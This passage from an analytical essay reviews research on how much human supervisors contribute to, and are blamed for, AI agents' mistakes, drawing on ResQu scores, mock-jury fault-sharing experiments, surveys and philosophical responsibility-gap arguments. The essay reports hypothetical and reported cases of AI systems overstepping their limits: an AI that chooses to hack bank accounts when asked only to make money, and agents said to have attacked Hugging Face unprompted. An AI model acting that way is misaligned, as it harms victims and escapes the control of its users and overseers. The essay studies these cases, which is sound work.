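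The human's score falls as the machine improves and rises as the human improves. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, it drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the score is 40% to 60% when their sensitivity is high and 60% to 80% when it is low, because a poor machine's advice is hardly worth following.

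The human's score also rises if the human and the designer disagree about which mistakes are worse. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the score is under 10% if the human and the designer agree, but can reach 40% to 50% if they disagree strongly. Similarly, a supervisor who is especially worried about false promises to customers could have good reason to overrule an email agent its developer tuned to resolve complaints quickly, even if the agent understands the complaints better.

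The score is the same whether the weapon waits for the human's approval or fires unless the human aborts, but only because the model leaves out time. In practice, someone who can only abort has to notice the problem before the weapon fires.

The assumption that the human has independent information matters most for AI agents, because a supervisor who reads only the agent's own summary may have little else to go on. A later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), repeats an example from the debate on weapons, in which an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. The operator authorises every shot but contributes nothing to the choice of targets. The paper makes the same point about the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made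 solely by automated processing. A bank can add a human to its loan process to comply, but if that person bases decisions largely on the software's output, they will probably contribute very little.

### Do people behave as the model predicts?

The same paper reports two laboratory experiments that compared the theoretical score of a perfectly rational person, the measured score calculated from what participants did, and participants' own view of their contribution.

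In the first experiment, 60 students played quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be taller, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

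The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by increasing the overlap. Every student used a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a good one, which was right 87% of the time. They worked through 100 items with each, knowing that only the last 50 would count. Afterwards they rated their agreement with three statements about how much they had relied on the system, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate a subjective score from 1 to 7.

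In the second experiment, 30 new students did the harder task with two good systems. One weighted mistakes much as the students' payments did. The other was extremely cautious and caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones.

| Student's task and system | Theoretical score | Measured score | Subjective score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
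| Hard task, good system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, good system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, good system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, good but very cautious system | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the correlation between the measured and theoretical scores is 0.98, which Douer and Meyer take as evidence that the model predicts real behaviour. But a correlation can be high even when the predicted levels are wrong. In both experiments, students with the hard task and a good system contributed over 30 percentage points more than the model predicted.

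This extra contribution made their decisions worse. They were worse than the system alone at telling good items from defective ones, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. According to Douer and Meyer, these students overestimated their own ability. An employer who wants supervisors to have more influence should first check that they have information the machine lacks.

The students' subjective scores followed the measured scores fairly closely, so people seem able to notice when they are contributing less. But the second experiment adds little support for this. Douer and Meyer report that the two measures matched exactly after rescaling, but with only two conditions, common methods of rescaling produce an exact match whenever both scores move in the same direction.

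Students' views of their contribution also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. A supervisor might likewise underestimate their part in a task because an agent seems impressive. The finding about students is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers did not vary students' opinions of the system separately from its quality.

The three statements behind the subjective score measure reliance on the system, not whether the student should answer for the result. A separate statement comes closer to the usual meaning of responsibility: "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." In the first experiment, students with the hard task and the good system gave this statement an average rating of 4.3 and their own contribution an average of 2.5. The questions differ too much to compare the numbers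 directly, but the answers are consistent with a belief that someone can contribute little and still be responsible.

Douer and Meyer used that statement to measure how students judged another person in the same situation. After rescaling the answers, they concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. That conclusion is doubtful because the statement about the other person was about responsibility, while the students' statements about themselves were about reliance. Rescaling can also remove a real difference in level between the two sets of answers.

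### The milk that went down the drain

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies ResQu to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory stores milk in 30 large containers. When a sensor reports that one is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a container is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can instead walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside. This takes about 15 minutes, and if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

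The containers empty so often that only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that they could tell by themselves, with 90% accuracy, whether a container was empty. If an operator believes there is still milk inside, the chance that the alert is false rises to about 0.22%. Pressing the button then costs an expected 11 shekels or so (0.0022 × 5,040), while checking costs an expected 748 or so. Checking would make sense only if the chance of a false alert exceeded roughly 13%.

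An operator who wants to minimise the factory's costs should therefore press the button after every alert, even a suspicious one. The sensor then completely determines what the operator does, so the operator's ResQu score is zero.

Five people at the factory rated, from 0% to 100%, how responsible an operator was for the losses in three invented scenarios. The raters were a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer.

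| Scenario | Loss | How they rated the operator's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The operator obeys a false alert half an hour after the shift supervisor filled the container | 10,000 shekels | Low according to the operator; full or close to it according to the other four |
| A tired operator obeys a false alert some hours after the container was filled | 2,000 shekels | Low according to the operator; full according to the production worker; partial according to the other three |
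| The operator doubts an alert and checks, but the alert is correct | 750 shekels | Low according to the operator and the quality manager; the other three still hold the operator responsible |

So three of the five held the operator responsible both for trusting the sensor and for doubting it. Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character rather than their situation. They warn that managers may blame operators who were right to trust the machine.

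This is a plausible risk, but the first scenario is a poor example of it. The score of zero is an average over all alerts, but a full container normally lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is much more suspicious than most. The shift supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask. A call would probably have been much easier than a trip up the ladder, but the calculation doesn't include that option. Douer and Meyer acknowledge in their laboratory paper that ResQu scores are averages and do not determine responsibility for a single past event.

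The second scenario fits the warning better, because the alert was believable. In the third, the operator departed from the cheapest policy, so the operator did cause the delay, even if checking seemed sensible. The five people may also have been rating different things. Someone who says that operators are "responsible" for the containers may be describing the operators' job rather than estimating how much they influenced the outcome. Whether it is fair to blame a person with little influence is a separate question.

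Douer and colleagues admit that the ratings are anecdotal, with only one person per job. They also say their earlier laboratory study found the same tendency to hold others more responsible than oneself, but the final version of that study reports no such difference.

The operator and the managers had different knowledge and interests as well as different points of view. An experiment can separate these influences by having one person do a task while another watches. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) paired participants in this way and compared how users and observers assessed the human's ability, the machine's ability and the human's causal responsibility.

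### When the supervisor's ability changes

ResQu gives one average score for a system that doesn't change, but a supervisor may become exhausted over the course of a day. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, model decisions under conditions that change over time. They use a different measure, causation strength, to estimate how much a machine influences a person's decision, and derive the person's causal responsibility from that. They tested the model on a decision between two categories.

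Saad and Meyer find that a machine has a major influence on a person only with certain combinations of human and machine ability. The machine needs high sensitivity, and even then it is unlikely to move a highly capable person away from their original position. The person's causal responsibility is also sensitive to changes in ability, such as those caused by fatigue. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". A reviewer may therefore contribute much less in the evening than in the morning, even though their job and authority have not changed.

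The capable person Saad and Meyer describe has an initial position to defend, but someone who first sees a case when an AI agent presents a finished plan may not. Researchers could test this inexpensively by having supervisors of equal ability record their own decisions either before or after seeing the agent's plan, then comparing how often the plan determines the result in each group.

### What the measures miss about agents

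Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to complete a task, and the supervisor is asked to approve each one separately and intervenes at random in 1% of them. If the agent's proposals are evenly split between two options, as in the refund example, the supervisor's score for a single step is 0.08. But the chance of at least one intervention during the task is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. An average over the steps also doesn't account for when the supervisor intervenes. An intervention at step 3 might change everything that follows, while one at step 40 might come after the agent has already sent the emails.

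More importantly, the ResQu score omits what the supervisor does before the agent starts. Suppose an employee decides each morning whether an agent will offer unhappy customers a refund or a replacement, and chooses each equally often. The agent always obeys, and the employee approves all its messages unchanged. An observer who knows what the agent selected can predict exactly what the customers get, so the employee's ResQu score is zero, even though the employee's decision that morning determined what every message offered.

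Scoring the instruction as well as the approval could correct this. But the instruction and the agent's selection each predict the result perfectly, so there is no unique way to divide the contribution between them using this calculation.

Permissions and tools are even harder to score because they may stay the same for months. When the system sent the 18,000 refund emails, it had access to live customer email and, as assumed earlier, no cap on volume. A setting that never varies has no entropy, so the retailer cannot tell from one deployment's records how much it contributed. A cap of 100 messages an hour could still have prevented most of the damage. The retailer would have to compare the system's behaviour with and without a cap, for example in a simulation, to measure its effect.

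Other methods are better suited to a single past event. Douer and Meyer describe one that counts how many other things would have had to be different for a person's choice to matter. If that number is N, the person's responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1). Suppose two reviewers approve a false email that only a veto from both would have stopped. Neither could have stopped it alone, but each could have if the other had vetoed it, so N is 1 and each scores one half. If a single veto would have been enough, N is 0 and each scores 1.

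These scores are not shares of a fixed total, so they don't show how to divide damages. Douer and Meyer also object that the method is deterministic and applies to a known set of past actions, while a designer needs an average over uncertain future cases. Someone investigating the refund emails does need to assess past actions, because the harm has already happened, but it may still be difficult to reconstruct what each party's choice changed.

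Another line of research examines strategic responsibility, meaning whether someone could have prevented an outcome. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance) combines it with causal responsibility in a formal model of several agents acting at once. The difference between the two would matter if the retailer's employee had a working stop button and didn't press it while the emails went out. The employee's ResQu score for approving every message would be zero with or without the button.

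## Whom do managers, observers and jurors blame?

People who assign blame for an AI agent's mistake usually have a short account of who did what, and seldom have the records needed to calculate how much the supervisor contributed. They interpret these accounts differently. Business leaders in a 2026 survey split almost evenly over which of three parties inside the company to blame. In an experiment the same year, about a third of mock jurors assigned part of the fault to the AI. When these jurors learned that the law does not allow this, they often moved that fault to the person who had used the AI, or to the victim.

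### Three answers inside the company

The survey comes from the Wharton School and the market research firm GBK Collective. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes it as the fourth in a yearly series, and Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports a sample of 1,416 leaders and employees of US enterprises. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter of respondents would hold the employee using an AI agent responsible for a serious mistake. Another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor and around 10% were unsure.

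Press accounts of the survey differ on who the respondents were and what they were asked. Entrepreneur reports that more than 1,000 business leaders were asked about "consequential" errors. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg's coverage, includes ordinary employees among the respondents and describes the question as who should be responsible for a chatbot's significant mistake. In either wording, "responsible" could refer to duty, blame or liability, so the respondents may disagree less than the percentages suggest.

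The reported answers also leave out the company as a whole, the party customers would most likely sue over the 18,000 refund emails.

Most managers in the survey keep a human in charge of what the AI produces. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48% let AI do work but require a person's approval before it takes effect, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. Despite these approvals, managers seem not to have settled whether the approver answers for the result. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders about responsibility, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

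### A jury that can blame the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame that people place on an AI when fault cannot legally be assigned to it. Real verdicts do not reveal this, because juries divide fault only among legal persons. In a preregistered experiment, the researchers recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through the survey platform Prolific.

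Participants first learned the study's definition of "legally relevant fault", which reduces negligence to three tests: lack of care, causation and foreseeability. A surgeon who doesn't wash his hands before an operation meets all three if the patient dies of an infection.

Each participant then judged two of four cases, which produced 398 records:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a scammer clones a woman's voice from her TikTok videos, and the victim falls for the scam without verifying it.
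- **Weight-loss plan:** a user passes an AI-written diet to a friend with kidney problems, who ignores a recommendation to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor hands an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reveals its contents.
- **Data loss:** an AI system deletes business data from a shared server. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels.

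The paper uses "deployer" for the company that offers the AI system, such as Microsoft with its Bing chatbot. "AI company" is clearer here, because an employer whose staff use an agent is also a deployer in the ordinary sense.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law turns percentages into money, and a calculator showed the consequences as they adjusted their figures.

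Before first dividing the fault, participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had an obligation to prevent it and been able to prevent it. These answers predicted well which parties would receive more blame. Among parties that a participant thought had caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more grounds for blame received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But the exact percentages, which compensation depends on, are much harder to predict. When a participant gave two parties identical answers, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

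Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension check for both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Counting each case separately, participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of 389 valid records (25%). The rate was 40% for the leaked manuscript and 37% for the data loss, but 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the diet. In the manuscript and data loss cases, the system itself leaked or deleted something, and the researchers had written the scenarios so that the AI company played a part in causing the harm.

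Participants who blamed the AI did not all see it as a separate actor. One gave it 65% of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but wrote that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed this. How much participants blamed the AI was at most weakly related to whether they thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel, with correlations of only about 0.1 for both.

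### Where the machine's share goes

When the researchers removed the AI from the list, its share had to go to someone. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when that share reaches the victim or the user instead of the AI company. Three participants in the manuscript case began with the same division and ended with different ones:

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
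| All three, with the AI on the list | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without it | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without it | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without it | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror C added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's, and took 10 off the company's.

Juror B is the difficult case. The user's and the victim's shares rose, but only because B scaled up the three remaining shares to total 100 again. The proportional benchmark for each party is its original share divided by the total that remains without the AI, which for the victim is 10 ÷ 85, or about 12%. B's answer contains no leakage against this benchmark, but it contains eight points on an absolute measure, which assumes that the company should absorb the AI's whole share. C's answer contains leakage on both measures, 25 points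 on the absolute one and about 17 on the proportional one.

| Where the AI's share leaked | Absolute measure (97 records) | Proportional measure (95 records) |
|---|---|---|
| To the victim only | 23 | 10 |
| To the user only | 31 | 13 |
| To both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

The researchers ignored changes of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was greater. The proportional measure leaves out two records in which the AI originally had all of the fault, because there was no remaining fault to scale up.

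The 73% depends on the view that a company should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues explain the case for this view by analogy with employees and products, but don't commit to it. Someone who rejects the view will see most of those 71 records as ordinary arithmetic.

The 27% figure has the opposite weakness. Suppose a juror assigns 20% of the fault to the victim, 20% to the user, 60% to the AI and none to the company, because the AI seemed to act by itself. The proportional benchmark then splits all the fault equally between the victim and the user. The victim's share rises from 20% to 50%, but the measure records no leakage. It therefore misses the jurors who separate an AI most sharply from its maker, even though their blame would have to shift the most to reach the company.

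Both percentages also cover only records in which jurors blamed the AI. As a share of all 389 valid records, leakage occurred in about 18% on the absolute measure and 7% on the proportional one. Some jurors may have changed their minds, but no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so it is unknown how often they would have done so anyway. The count of leaks also does not give the average effect, because shifts of fault toward the company and toward the victim would offset each other in an average but not in a count.

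### When one percentage point decides who pays

American law uses these percentages to calculate compensation, and the rules differ between states. Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury assigns 1% of the fault to the victim, 1% to defendant A and 98% to defendant B.

| Rule | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | The victim's own share reduces the award | The victim can recover $99,000 |
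| Contributory negligence | Any fault by the victim bars the claim | The victim recovers nothing |
| Proportionate liability | Each defendant owes only its own share | A owes $1,000 and B owes $98,000 |
| Joint and several liability | The victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault | A may have to pay all $99,000 |

Joint and several liability matters most when one defendant has no money. If B is bankrupt, the victim gets $1,000 under proportionate liability and $99,000 under joint and several liability.

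Under contributory negligence, a victim who is 1% at fault recovers nothing, and under joint and several liability, a defendant who is 1% at fault can owe the whole award. Many states set these thresholds near 50% instead. With a 50% bar, a victim who is 49% at fault in this example would recover $51,000, and one who is 50% at fault would recover nothing. With a 51% threshold for joint and several liability, only a defendant who bears most of the fault can owe the whole award.

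A juror who dislikes the result could avoid it by changing the share of fault they assign. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues told two-thirds of participants about one of these four cliff rules and the rest only about the two rules without cliffs. They predicted that people who knew about a cliff rule would move the fault to the side of the cliff that helped the victim.

Very few records crossed the threshold. In the groups that learned a cliff rule, 10 of 258 did (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the other group. Nine of those ten helped the victim. The estimated effects of the four rules ranged from 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and none was statistically significant by itself. The pooled effect was 3.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6.

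Nguyen and colleagues report that nobody who explained crossing a threshold acknowledged the rule or its effect on the money, although one participant wrote that the company "should be fined at a higher rate". Another participant raised the AI company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the full award, on the assumption that it had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe. The case mentioned no such assurance. A third lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, repeated an earlier explanation almost word for word and called the change "a small adjustment".

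The low counts are weaker evidence of honest fact-finding than they appear. Jurors are tempted to adjust their findings only when the victim's share of fault is just past a threshold where compensation drops sharply. Under contributory negligence, only 23% of the relevant records were in the range the researchers had chosen in advance as suitable for the test. The survey also reminded participants of their earlier answers, which makes it awkward to change them. For the 51% threshold, where the estimate was highest, the confidence interval extends to almost 15 points, so a fairly large effect remains possible.

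### Should the AI company be liable for the user's share?

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to proportionate liability. If two or more parties negligently deployed or used generative AI and together caused a harm that cannot be divided, they would be jointly and severally liable. The victim of a careless user with no money could then collect full damages from an AI company that had also been careless.

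If the manuscript's author lost $100,000, Juror C's division would make the company liable for $30,000 and the user for $45,000. If the user cannot pay, the author gets $30,000 under proportionate liability and $75,000 under the exception. But the exception makes the company guarantee all 45 of the user's points, including the 35 that C thought the user deserved from the start. Only the other 10 came from the second division, when the AI was no longer on the list. The exception also does nothing about the 15 points that C added to the author's own fault, which still cost the author $15,000.

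The proposal therefore addresses the problem of insolvent users, which is older than blame leakage. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not help when fault leaks only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 records. It would help only partly in another 17. It also requires the jury to find the company at least slightly at fault. Among participants who judged both the kidnapping and the diet, the company received no fault in 88% of records, and those victims would have gained nothing.

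A more direct remedy would be to let jurors assign fault to the AI and then add that share to the company's. Courts already do something like this with employees. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Doing the same with AI would protect both victims and users from leakage. But it would require legislators or judges to treat software as capable of fault, at least on a verdict form, and jurors who knew the company would bear the AI's share might assign fault differently.

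An exception has good precedents. Nevada and Oregon generally limit each defendant's liability to its own share but preserve joint and several liability for certain kinds of pollution. The EU's revised product liability rules also allow joint and several liability where several businesses are liable for the same damage. Colorado, by contrast, applies a relative-fault rule to discrimination claims over automated decisions.

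The main objection is that a small AI company that was 5% at fault could owe almost all the damages, with only a worthless claim against the user to recover them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this might slow innovation by smaller firms, but think that stronger incentives to prevent and insure against harm would justify it. They also argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay, since so few participants crossed a cliff in the experiment. However, participants never learned that the user could not pay, which is the fact most likely to tempt a sympathetic juror. Judges often keep such evidence from real juries too, but jurors can guess that a private individual has less money than an AI company.

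The exception might change little for employees, because vicarious liability already lets a customer claim from the employer. The exception would matter more for someone who uses an agent at home, or for customers of a small deployer that goes bankrupt.

### The one who orders and the one who acts

The cases that Nguyen's team used differ in too many ways to show what makes observers blame a user more than an AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) keeps one story and changes a few details at a time. In the basic version, a user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does it by hacking bank accounts. British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. Different parties' ratings did not have to add up to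 100.

Fifty people read the basic version in the first study. They gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself:

| What the user and the AI decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user ordered the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money; the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
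| The AI decided to seek money and chose to hack | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado interpret this as an effect of autonomy. An AI that follows an order seems to have little choice, so people shift the blame to the person who gave the order. In similar research with two humans, people generally saw the one who carried out the act as its main cause, perhaps because a human can refuse.

This is close to the direct test of autonomy that Nyilasy's team did not run, but the first two rows differ in more than autonomy. The user ordered a crime in the first and made an innocent request in the second, which alone would explain much of the fall in blame from 87 to 50. The second and third rows are a cleaner comparison because the user asked for nothing illegal in either, and there the extra autonomy made almost no difference. Observers seem to care whether the AI chose the harmful method but, once it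 has, to care little whether it also chose the goal.

In the third study, another 160 people read versions in which the AI gave the instruction and the human acted on it:

| | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
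| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

When the instruction specified the hack, participants blamed the human more than the AI, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When the instruction left the method open, they blamed whoever did the hacking, human or AI. But whoever did the hacking had also chosen that method, so the result does not separate blame for acting from blame for deciding.

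A human who chose to hack still received more blame than an AI that did the same, with scores of 94 and 74. An agent's part in a bad decision might not excuse the supervisor's, at least if the supervisor chose the method.

### More parties in the story

Adding the developer to the story lowered ratings of the user but barely changed those of the AI. In the fourth study, the developer either had found in testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway, or had failed to run the tests. In both versions, participants judged the developer to be a strong cause of the harm. When the user had ordered the hack, participants saw the developer as best able to foresee the harm but still blamed the user most.

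The user's ratings fell most when the user had asked only for money, even though the user in that version had also left the AI unsupervised after giving the instruction, which was an extra reason for blame. Observers may judge a careless supervisor less harshly once they hear that the developer was careless too.

Describing the AI in more detail also shifted blame. In the fifth study, the system had two parts, a language model that planned the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the user had ordered the hack, the split made little difference. When the user had only asked for money, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, and the tool received more blame (79) than the model (70). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many actors a story contains. A lawyer could exploit this by presenting an agent as a planner, a tool, a memory and a set of connections,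 each with its own maker.

Some of the difference in ratings from the earlier version could come from who took part. The researchers recruited separate groups for each study, and participants in the last three were seven to nine years older on average than those in the second. A single experiment that randomly assigned people to a story with or without a developer would settle this.

None of the five studies covers the most likely workplace mistake, in which an agent faithfully follows an honest but careless instruction. The employee behind the refund emails intended no harm, unlike the user who ordered a hack, but did make the error, unlike the user who only asked for money. Observers could reasonably assign that employee any level of blame between those two users' levels.

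### When a person and a machine share the driving

Drivers supervised machines before office workers did, and studies conflict on whether people blame the driver or the machine more. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2020 experiment led by Edmond Awad found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less than the human one. A 2021 experiment led by Matija Franklin found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation it tested. Carro and Lagnado cite Franklin's experiment and a later one as evidence that people blame the vehicle more.

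Nguyen and colleagues think that whether people blame an automated driver more or less than a human depends on what is being compared. Dividing blame between two drivers who both failed is a different task from judging how badly an automated driver did compared with a human. People might hold automated cars to a higher standard in general and still think that a human at the wheel had the last chance to prevent the crash.

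If an agent drafts a false refund message and an employee approves it, both have made a mistake, as in Awad's case. If Awad's result extends to office work, observers would blame the employee more than the agent. This is only a guess, because everyone understands a driver's duty to watch the road, while firms often leave a reviewer's duty vague. Crashes also kill or injure people, which may make observers keener to blame a human.

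Carro and Lagnado cite a 2021 study by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer as showing that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision, while Nguyen and colleagues cite it as showing that blame for the three was relatively similar. Both descriptions could be fair if the difference was small, but they give readers different impressions of the result.

### From a short story to a verdict

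Short written cases, which psychologists call vignettes, are useful for finding out which facts influence blame, and in which direction. Researchers can change one fact, such as whether a human or an AI chose to hack a bank, and keep the rest the same, which they can't do with real trials.

These experiments are much less useful for predicting what a jury would award. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had done what. In a real case, the sides would argue over whether the AI chose the method, what the user typed and what the developer knew. Participants in Nguyen's experiment typically spent about 48 minutes on the study and decided alone. Real jurors listen to lawyers who have an interest in blaming someone else, and then have to persuade each other.

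Real jurors also start from the rule in Nguyen's second phase, that the AI cannot be given a percentage, without first being asked to give it one. Someone who has just assigned the AI 15% has to reassign those 15 points, while a juror who never considered the AI as a candidate may divide the shares differently. Researchers could check this by giving a second group only the three legal persons from the start and comparing the average shares.

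Research on actual juries gives some reason to think that jurors consider the consequences of their findings. Nguyen and colleagues cite a comparison by Eli Best and John Donohue of states that bar a claim when the victim bears most of the fault and states that only reduce the award. Juries in states with the bar were less likely to assign the victim more than 50% of the fault. This is consistent with jurors adjusting their figures to avoid the bar, but the states may also differ in other ways, including the kinds of case that reach a jury.

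Valerie Hans, whose work the paper also cites, found little support for the popular belief that juries blame companies simply because they are rich. The jurors she studied held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, which would count against an AI company. But they were also suspicious of injured people, which could make them more likely to blame the victim.

Blame is also a poor guide to who people think should pay. In a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, which Nguyen's team cites, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. A juror who assigns the user 45% of the fault may mean only that the user behaved badly, but under proportionate liability the user would owe 45% of the loss.

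## When is it fair to hold the supervisor responsible?

Surveys and mock juries show whom people blame, but not whether the blame is fair. Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what they were doing. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail lacks control, while a nurse who gives the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle has control but lacks knowledge.

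In Walter's account of the refund emails, the employee seems to meet both conditions, because the instructions contained a mistake that a test might have revealed. The case would be harder if the employee had written a clear instruction and tested it, and the agent had still sent false cancellations. The arguments below lead to different conclusions about this "clear-instruction version".

### Machines that nobody controls

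Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines undermine both conditions at once. The argument has five premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they know about and can control.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is responsible while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.
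3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings its maker cannot predict. Its maker cannot read what it has learned, because a neural network stores this as a mass of numbers.
4. People often cannot supervise the machine, because it is too fast or has information they lack.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

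It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The mistake is also not a flaw in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

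Matthias's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. He dismisses statistical predictions because, he says, knowing how well most lifts perform is no guarantee against error. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without having such a guarantee. A manufacturer who knows that the system will sometimes strand people can warn buyers and add an override button. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings.

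Walter's version of the refund story has no gap, because the mistake was in a human's instructions. The version with clear instructions fits the argument better, though not perfectly. Most current language models do not keep learning as the lift does, since training fixes their internal numbers before release, but their makers still cannot reliably predict what they will do. The fourth premise also seems to hold, because nobody can read 50 messages a minute. However, supervision was impossible only because somebody let the system run that fast, and the retailer could have slowed it down.

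### The weapon that chooses

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for trial and rejects each:

- **The programmer** may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target. A system that learns may also make choices that the programmer could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
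- **The commander** accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders do not determine what it attacks.
- **The machine** is not a fit object of punishment, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not mature enough to bear responsibility themselves.

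This argument applies only to machines that are autonomous in a strong sense, acting from their own ends. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his day lacked this autonomy and were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. An email agent that misreads a customer database is also much more like a stray shell than like a child soldier. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without being told to are a harder case.

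Sparrow's moral premise is also specific to killing. The relatives of someone killed are entitled to know who decided on the death and why. A customer who receives a false cancellation is owed a correction, and perhaps money, but doesn't need someone to blame.

One of Sparrow's points does apply to office work. A fighter pilot may have the final say on whether to fire, but relies on software that marks each aircraft as friend or enemy. A supervisor who approves a plan after reading only the agent's summary is in much the same position, so adding an approval step does not automatically make it fair to blame the approver.

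### Responsibility for switching it on

People can be responsible for letting a system act even if they can't control each thing it does. For example, someone who lights a bonfire on a windy day can't control where the sparks go, but they did choose to light the fire.

The two conditions then apply to this earlier choice. The person must have made it freely and been able to know what type of harm might follow. False messages were a foreseeable type of harm even in the clear-instruction version, so whoever let the system send thousands of messages without a limit can be blamed for the scale of the harm. That person may not be the employee. If the IT department granted the access and a manager demanded the emails that afternoon, the employee had little say in the decision.

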